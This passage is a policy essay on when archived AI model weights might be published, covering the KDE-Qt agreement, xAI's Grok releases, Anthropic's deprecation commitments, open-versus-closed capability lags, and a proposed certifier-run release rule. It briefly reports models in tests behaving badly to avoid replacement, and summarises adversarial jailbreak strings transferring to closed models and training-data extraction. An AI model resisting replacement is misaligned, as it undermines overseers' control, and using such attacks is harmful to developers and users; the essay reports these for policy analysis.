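Even this careful contract could be read in more than one way. Qt's owner released some updates to version 5.15 only to paying customers, while version 6.2 was available to everyone. On a KDE mailing list, one developer thought the contract allowed this because it did not specifically mention major versions. Astals Cid (2022), in *Qt 5.15 LTS and KDE-Qt agreement*, read the second condition as covering every release, which meant the company would have had to publish 5.15.3 freely by 4 March 2022. Astals Cid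 is now one of KDE's two members on the board, so that reading could matter in a future dispute.

Schoen and colleagues report that the conditions for using the foundation's licence never arose, and that Qt's owners have generally done more than the contract required. The threat of the foundation using its licence may have made them comply, or they may have had good commercial reasons to keep publishing free versions. No Oslo court has had to decide whether to enforce the clause.

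The foundation's power is also limited in a way that matters for AI, since its licence covers only the free editions, outside contributions and other code that the company has already published. If the company kept a new commercial version secret, the foundation could not publish it. It could release only the last public code, on terms that would help a competitor replace the company.

### The Grok releases

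xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk and renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026, has gone furthest towards a practice of publishing old models. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, recorded the first of these in March 2024, when the company published the weights of Grok-1 under a standard open licence.

In August 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok 2.5, xAI's best model of the previous year, was now open and that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. xAI's download page, *Grok 2*, uses the older name and describes a model "trained and used at xAI in 2024". The files take up about 500 gigabytes, and the recommended setup uses eight powerful graphics processors. Users have since made at least ten compressed versions and seven retrained ones, so deleting the original would achieve little.

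Despite Musk's wording, Grok 2 is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Anyone can download the weights, but according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, the licence puts conditions on commercial use and forbids using the model to train other large AI models.

In February 2026, six months after August 2025, somebody asked Musk whether Grok 3 would be openly available, and he answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Users were still complaining in July that it had not been released. The source for those complaints, 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, summarises a Reddit discussion and would be weak evidence on its own.

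In September 2026, SpaceXAI's public list of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub included Grok-1 but not Grok 3. This doesn't prove that Grok 3 was unpublished, since Grok 2 is missing from the same list but is available on another site, Hugging Face. In November, Goodtech's *« Nous ne proposons pas de modèles open source »* (2026) reported Musk's statement that his companies offer no open-source models. He was answering a question about Chinese models in the coding tool Cursor, not about Grok 3, and the statement is hard to reconcile with Grok-1, whose licence is open source by any usual definition. Together, these sources suggest that Grok 3 was still unpublished at least seven months after it was due.

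It is also unclear whether the company meant to tie the release to a date or an event. "About 6 months" sounds like a date, but TechBriefly describes a pattern of opening a model once its successors are stable, which would be an event. Grok 3 is late by either test. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had reached Grok 4.6, its second flagship model in about a month. The company may have decided that Grok 3 is still valuable or still risky, or it may have lost interest. Because it never said what the six months were for, outsiders can't tell which of these reasons would justify more delay.

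### Anthropic's retired models

Anthropic has promised to preserve its old models without promising to publish them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company said it would keep the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of every model it used significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave several reasons. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In tests, some models had behaved badly when they had no other way to avoid being replaced. The most speculative reason was that models might have interests of their own.

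Anthropic said that preserving past models means it can make them available again. Its current list of models, *Model deprecations*, adds that the company "hopes" to do so "at some point". This statement gives neither a date nor an event for release, so it would not satisfy the International Council on Archives.

Retirement would be an easy event to use as a trigger for releasing a model, but it indicates very little about whether the release would be dangerous. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model and posts the dates. From January to November 2026 it retired eight models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which it withdrew exactly a year after the date in the model's technical name. The company retires models to make room on its computers for new ones, so it can retire a model that is still more capable than any the public can download.

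Claude Opus 3, a model from March 2024, was the first to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it running. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that all paying users of its chat service can still use the model, and that developers can apply for access through its programming interface, which the company said it would grant liberally. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays, after the model said in an interview that it wanted to share its "musings and reflections".

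This is continued access, which differs from publishing the weights. Users send questions to a copy of Opus 3 that runs on computers Anthropic controls. It is as if an archive kept a file closed but let its staff answer readers' questions from it. A researcher can study how the model responds, but can't examine its inner workings or retrain it.

Giving people access to a model is much easier to reverse than publishing its weights, so it is a safer way to correct a closure that has lasted too long. But it costs the developer more. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number, and it has not committed to doing this for every model. Published weights would cost the company almost nothing to keep available, because other people would store and run them. When Anthropic writes about making past models "publicly available again", it probably means something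 like the Opus 3 arrangement, though the phrase could also cover publishing weights.

### Keeping the weights until they are safe

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does. If the company failed, the weights would lose that protection just as its creditors were deciding what to keep, sell or erase. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggested that Anthropic could arrange for others to take over the weights if it closed before they could be released safely, and to keep them until release was safe.

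Mowshowitz's proposal adds a successor to take over the weights and a trigger for reviewing whether to keep them closed, both of which Anthropic's promise lacks. Mowshowitz doesn't say who would review the weights or by what standard. The successor would also need money, secure storage and a reason to reconsider the closure, or the weights could stay closed indefinitely, like the records of El Salvador's truth commission.

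Mowshowitz does not want Anthropic to publish the weights of its retired models now, partly because they contain trade secrets. An old model could show competitors how the company trains its current ones, much as the records of an old spy satellite could reveal something about its successors. Mowshowitz also doubts that publication would be good for the models, if their welfare matters, because strangers could do anything they liked with the copies. Janus, a pseudonymous commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, reports that Opus 3 tends to favour publication only as a last resort and prefers trustworthy keepers. Another commentator, Pliny the Liberator, argues that publishing the weights would be best for long-term safety, but gives no details in the quoted passage.

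In October 2026 a supporter of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with devoted users, proposed a simpler trigger for release. OpenAI should publish a model's weights, the supporter argued, once it no longer develops the model. OpenAI did publish the weights of two models in August 2025, but both were new.

The proposal resembles Qt's rule for abandoned operating systems, and it would help users who have lost a model they valued. It would need something like Qt's definition of an important release, or OpenAI could postpone publication for years by making a small change to an old model every few months. It depends on what the owner is doing rather than on what others could do with the material, as does France's rule for weapons its forces no longer use.

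### What makes a promise binding

The promises already made differ in how much they leave to the developer:

| Promise | What triggers release | Who certifies it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Source License | A date, at most four years after each version appears | Nobody has to | Users can rely on the licence that came with their copy |
| KDE Free Qt agreement | Usually a year without a required free release, then three months' notice | A board on which KDE wins ties | A court can order the company to comply |
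| Grok 3 | "About 6 months" from August 2025 | SpaceXAI | Criticism |
| Anthropic's retired models | Nothing stated | Nobody named | Criticism, if anyone finds out |

Anthropic has promised only to preserve its models' weights, so it would break that promise if it lost or deleted them, but not if it kept them closed. Outsiders would have trouble noticing a loss or deletion because they can't inspect the company's storage. Anthropic still has its own reason to be careful, because, Mowshowitz argues, future models will learn from their training data how developers treated earlier ones and may behave accordingly.

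Musk's statement about Grok 3 was easy to check but probably impossible to enforce. Users signed no contract, and a court would be unlikely to treat a social media post as one. The Qt agreement is enforceable because KDE insisted on a written contract when Trolltech needed its goodwill. Users of a retired AI model rarely have such bargaining power, although a large customer or a government might.

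A contract would still not be enough if the developer held the only copy, because a court cannot make a company hand over weights it has already deleted. For a model's users to have the same protection as Qt's users, someone outside the company would need to hold a copy from the start, which is the purpose of escrow.

A binding promise could force a developer to publish a dangerous model. Suppose that in August 2025 xAI had signed a contract to publish Grok 3 in six months, then discovered in January that the model gave real help to people building weapons. It would have had to publish the weights anyway or break the contract. Qt's foundation can safely insist on its deadline because old interface code hurts nobody. An AI developer could reasonably refuse to promise that it will release a model on a set date or when it retires the model, but still agree to release it after an event that showed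 the danger had passed.

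## A trigger for archived models based on capability spread

A developer could agree to publish an archived model's weights once openly downloadable models can do the same things. By then, anyone who wanted to misuse it could do as much harm with an open model, so releasing the archived model should add little danger. Like the foreign availability test for exports, this rule depends on what people can already get elsewhere. However, nobody could undo a mistaken release.

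The rule needs a precise definition of a match. Let *c* be the archived model's score on a test, and *O*(*t*) the best score that any open model has reached by date *t*. Open models match the archived model on the first date when:

**O(t) ≥ c**

The lag is the time from the closed model's release to that date.

### How far open models trail

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best model overall, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best model overall had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. The best open model trailed the best closed one by eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's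 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Scores on the index are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It considered a closed model "not significantly better" than an open one, and the open model to have caught up, if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. A release rule should use the stricter test, because the looser one resolves uncertainty in favor of publishing.

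Raschka (2026) used a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights came out. Several leading open models were about two to six months behind at launch. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175. The smallest recent gap was 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A month later Kimi was still the best open model, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

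Raschka's method can date a match too early. Suppose a closed model scores 345 in September and an open one scores 337 in November. If no earlier closed model reached 337, the method gives a lag of two months, even though the September model is still ahead. A release rule has to start from the archived model's score, here 345, and take effect only when an open model reaches it.

Other estimates are similar. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds et al., 2026), a report by the site where many developers publish open weights, puts the lag at two to five months, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). That estimate uses the AI World leaderboard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long each task would take a person.

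### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 147.15. The first open model to score higher appears to have been Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which was released 120 days later, on 27 January 2026, and scored 148.22.

DeepSeek-V3.2, another open Chinese model, had come close on 1 December 2025 with 146.46. That is well within Epoch's uncertainty range for Sonnet 4.5, which is about 144 to 154. Under the looser test, DeepSeek-V3.2 might have counted as a match after 63 days. The choice of test could therefore have changed the date by two months, even if everyone had agreed on the scores.

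If Anthropic had promised to publish every model five years after release, it would publish Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2030, 56 months after Kimi K2.5 overtook it. If a model's general abilities spread two to five months after its release, a five-year rule would open the model 55 to 58 months after that. Counting the five years from retirement would add another year or so.

### Setting a date from today's lag

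A developer could choose a much earlier date, such as five months after release, because open models have recently taken about that long to match closed ones. This would work only while the lag stayed the same. If the lag grew to ten months, the model would come out five months before any open model matched it. If the lag shrank to two months, the model would stay closed three months too long. Under the earlier example's weighting, in which a month of exposure is nine times as bad as a month of needless closure, the first mistake has a harm score of 45 and the second has a score of 3.

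The lag has already changed that much. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an analysis of more than 300 open models, found gaps ranging from 2.2 to 9.8 months. The widest was for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 the next month, and by Raschka's count it was 130 days, or about four months, behind.

Policy as well as engineering could change the lag between open and closed models. Chinese developers make most of the popular open models, so American controls on advanced chips could slow them and lengthen the lag. Developers can also stop releasing their best models openly. Alibaba has released many open models, but Epoch AI's data list its Qwen3-Max as available only through the company's own service. A fixed release date would not adjust for these changes, but a rule that waits for open models to match the archived model would keep it closed for longer if open models fell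 behind.

### Matched before they retire

Developers often retire models after little more than a year, so the general condition may already be met when a model enters the archive. The table compares Epoch AI's scores with Anthropic's published retirement dates.

| Closed model | Released | Open model with a higher score | Published | Closed model retires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (144.7) | 5 August 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (145.8) | 25 July 2025 | 5 August 2026 |
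| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (147.2) | 29 September 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 27 January 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) | 24 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | 20 April 2026 | 22 January 2027 |

In each case, people could download a higher-scoring model at least nine months before the closed one was retired. If a general score were the only condition, Anthropic would have to publish each of these models on the day it was retired. A company that wanted to keep such models closed would need another reason, and the rule would at least require the company to state it.

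The index also probably misses some of what customers wanted. The first row shows that an open model had already outscored Opus 4.1 eleven days before Anthropic released it. Customers would hardly have paid for Opus 4.1 if the two models had been interchangeable.

The condition would matter more for a model that its developer withdraws early. Anthropic marked Claude Mythos Preview as deprecated in June 2026, though it has not set a retirement date. Two months earlier, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had rated the model's improvement in hacking ability among the largest since it began testing. If Anthropic had retired the model that summer, its weights would have entered the archive while it was still well ahead in hacking ability of any open model AISI had tested.

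### Hacking ability spreads more slowly

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on hacking alone. The institute gave them 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. It also had them attack simulated company networks, including one 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours.

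GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the long attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the strongest open models for hacking, did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5 on this attack. It was published in April, three months after Kimi K2.5 had overtaken Sonnet 4.5 in general ability.

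AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill, but the attack fails either way.

Other tests also show that open models are further behind closed ones at hacking than their general scores suggest. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

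The gap can be much wider in other subjects. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on a test of scientific work, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent and most of the open models tested scored below 10 percent. On a software engineering test in the same report, two open models came within a point of Claude Fable 5. The gap in science matters more if the danger is that a model could help someone develop a biological weapon.

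It also matters whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score then overstates how well it can answer new ones. A rule based only on public tests could therefore trigger the release of an archived model several months too early.

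A developer might also hold back a dangerous ability from an open model. Suppose leaving material about cyberattacks out of the model's training lowers its score on a hacking test from 90 to 80 percent but hardly changes its general score. An archived model with the same general score could still get 90 percent on the hacking test. But somebody with the open model's weights might recover some of the lost ability by training the model on the missing material.

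### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Because of that possibility, a certifier should compare models after someone has tried to make them dangerous. OpenAI did this before it published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning.

They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the results with those of closed and open models.

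Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with existing open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The slight increase is informative because gpt-oss was not the best open model overall. Epoch AI scores the larger version at 140.8, five points below the Qwen3 model Alibaba had published eleven days earlier. A rule based on general scores would have easily approved gpt-oss, although OpenAI's tests suggested it might add to what open models could do in biology.

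OpenAI was judging its own product and wanted to publish it, so an outsider might have set a stricter standard. But the method suits archived models well. The developer has kept the weights, so a certifier can retrain the old model and run it on tests that did not exist when it was new. Newer tests are useful because two models can both score 98 percent on an old test even if one is much stronger on harder problems. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, used different benchmarks for different eras when it compared open and closed models.

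### When each release justifies the next

The main objection to the rule is that each release could justify another. One company publishes a model because it is only slightly more dangerous than the best open one. That model then becomes the best open one, so a second company publishes something slightly more dangerous still. If each release adds two points on a hacking test, ten releases add 20, even though no single release made a large change.

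OpenAI accepted that gpt-oss might add slightly to the dangerous abilities already available in open models. A stricter rule for archived models can avoid most of this increase by keeping each model closed until open models do at least as well on every test of a dangerous ability. Its release then cannot raise the best open score on any of those tests.

Measurement errors could still let the level creep up. A developer with twenty archived models might test them all, and some would pass only because the tests understated their capabilities. Requiring two open models to match the archived model would reduce this risk. The certifier should also exclude from the comparison any archived models already released under the rule, and any models built from them, so that one mistaken release can't be used to justify another.

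A harder form of the objection is that the least careful developer would determine when archived models are released. If one company recklessly published a model that could plan attacks, every archive could then publish models with the same ability. Withholding those models would not undo the first release, but releasing them could add to the danger. Another model might be easier to run, or it might make different mistakes, so that attackers could check each model's answers against the other's.

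The open models that match an archived model should be at least as easy to run as it is, particularly when it is small. If the only open match needs a rack of servers and the archived model fits on a gaming computer, publishing the archived model would give the capability to many more people. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year, which is slower than for open models generally.

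Supporters of open models reply that defenders benefit too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as criminals can.

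This argument matters less for archived models than for new ones. If a matching open model already exists, the archived one adds little to what either defenders or attackers can do. Its main value is to researchers who want to compare models or examine how an old one worked, and to people who miss using it. Those benefits are not urgent, so a developer can wait until the match is clear.

A match also doesn't mean that an ability has become harmless. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The danger would remain even if publishing an older model that could do the same added little to it.

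### What spread does not remove

An archived model's weights may contain information that no other model's do, such as personal data, even if open models can do everything it can. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and people can get them to repeat those parts. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses. Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages.

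Much of this training text was already on the public web, which weakens the case for closure. The case is stronger if a developer trained the model on customers' private conversations. Those customers could be in their twenties, and a rule like Victoria's 75-year closure for adults would keep the weights closed until about 2100.

Releasing a model's weights also reveals trade secrets that competitors want, such as how many layers the model has and how they fit together. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) worked out one such detail, the internal width of two older OpenAI models, and recovered their final layers for less than $20. This shows that outsiders can learn some of this information without the weights, but only a small part.

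It is less clear how much a company would lose by publishing the rest. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data. Their developers seem to have thought they could publish weights and still keep their most valuable methods secret. A year-old archived model also reveals less about current methods with each new generation of models.

The third problem is that an old model may resemble one that its developer still offers. An attacker who has the weights can search systematically for text that defeats the old model's safeguards, then try the same text on its successor. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) similarly used open models to find strings of characters that made a chatbot answer harmful requests, and many of those strings also worked on closed models.

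The strings worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers suggested this was because they developed the strings on Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, an attack found on a retired model might work especially well on a successor built from it. There is little public evidence about how quickly this effect fades from one generation to the next.

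France keeps a closed prison's plans secret while similar prisons are in use, and a developer could likewise keep an archived model closed while related models are in service. Outsiders may not know which prisons are similar or which models are related, so the developer should have to tell the certifier which models still in service share an origin with the archived one.

### A sample rule

A rule along these lines might read as follows:

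1. **Tests.** When the developer retires a model, it names the dangerous abilities that justify closure, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and an outside certifier chooses the tests for each. At least half the tests use questions that have never been public.
2. **Match.** The certifier removes the safeguards from the archived model and trains it to do as well as possible on each dangerous ability. It does the same with open models. At least two open models, from unrelated developers, must each equal or beat the archived one on every ability. Neither may be harder to run.
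3. **Waiting period.** The weights stay closed for six months after the second match. If the certifier finds an error in that time, the period starts again after a new match.
4. **Other harms.** The certifier checks for memorised private data. The developer may also delay release while it offers a model with the same origin, or for up to three years to protect trade secrets.
5. **Review.** If the weights are still closed two years after retirement, the developer must show the certifier which test remains unmatched or which other harm remains. The certifier publishes its decision and repeats the review every two years.

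Each of the two matching models must pass every test because a single model is easier for one person to use than several. If one open model is good at finding weaknesses in software and another at planning a long attack, an archived model that is good at both could still be more dangerous than either.

The waiting period gives people time to notice mistakes, such as an open model that did well because its developer had trained it on the test questions. It also lets them see what happens once the ability is widely available. If criminals start using the open models in a way nobody expected, the certifier may need to add a test.

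AISI and CAISI already do much of this kind of testing, and running the tests is cheap. At the prices AISI lists, ten attempts at a long simulated attack would cost about $850 with Opus 4.5 and $460 with GLM-5.2. Retraining the models and paying experts would cost far more. A government institute might have its own reasons for keeping a model closed, so the rule should require it to publish its results, though not the private test questions.

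The rule might allow the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fairly soon. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, got as far as Opus 4.5 on the long attack, and so presumably further than Sonnet 4.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 might have been the second match; AISI planned to test it once its weights were public at the end of July. The waiting period would then end in late January 2027, two months after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5. This assumes that both open models also matched Sonnet 4.5 in biology, where much less evidence is public, and that Anthropic no longer offered a closely related model.

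The table compares this rule with two simpler ones.

| | Five years after retirement | Review by the developer | Sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 opens | 30 November 2031 | When Anthropic decides | Early 2027 at the earliest |
| Open models stop improving | It opens anyway | It probably stays closed | It stays closed, with published reasons |
| The developer does nothing | It opens if somebody else holds a copy | It stays closed | The certifier can still test and release it if it holds a copy |
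| Work required | Almost none | As much as the developer chooses | Repeated testing by outside experts |

The five-year date is the easiest for researchers to plan around, and it would probably be safe for most of today's models. But it would treat a model like Mythos Preview the same as one that open models had overtaken before its release. The developer could tell them apart by reviewing each model, but would have little reason to do so. The sample rule costs more than either, and it depends on a competent, independent certifier that still exists when the match occurs.

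### Whether to keep a ceiling

The sample rule has no ceiling, so a model could stay closed indefinitely if open models never matched it. For paper records, an automatic ceiling is usually a good idea because it opens the files that everyone has forgotten. To see why weights are different, let *p* be the chance that a model is still dangerous when it reaches the ceiling, *H* the harm from publishing it if it is, and *B* the benefit from publishing it if it is not. The ceiling does more good than harm if:

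**p × H < (1 − p) × B**

If *p* is 10 percent, the harm has to be less than nine times the benefit. An old police file might meet that condition, since it can hurt only the people named in it and may be unlike anything else a historian can find. A dangerous model could hurt people anywhere, and many copies could run at once. Publishing an obsolete model also has only a modest benefit when people can already download better ones.

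The rule would also make *p* larger. By the time of the ceiling, the certifier would have released most of the archived models that open models had matched. The rest would include a few that nobody had yet tested and those with abilities that had never spread. An automatic ceiling would release both groups.

The case for a ceiling is that institutions may fail to review closures properly. A certifier could lose its funding, or renew closures out of habit, as American agencies seem to do with patent secrecy orders. If the developer failed, a buyer might have no interest in reviewing the weights. A fixed deadline could prompt them to act, as one did with the Kennedy records.

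A possible compromise is to limit how long a model can stay closed without a decision. Fifteen years after retirement, the weights would open unless the certifier had tested the model within the past two years and named an ability that open models still lacked. If the certifier no longer existed, a court or another public body would have to appoint a new one before anything opened. The limit would then lose its main advantage, which is that it works even when nobody is paying attention. A time lock would keep that advantage, but nobody could stop the release of a model that was still dangerous.
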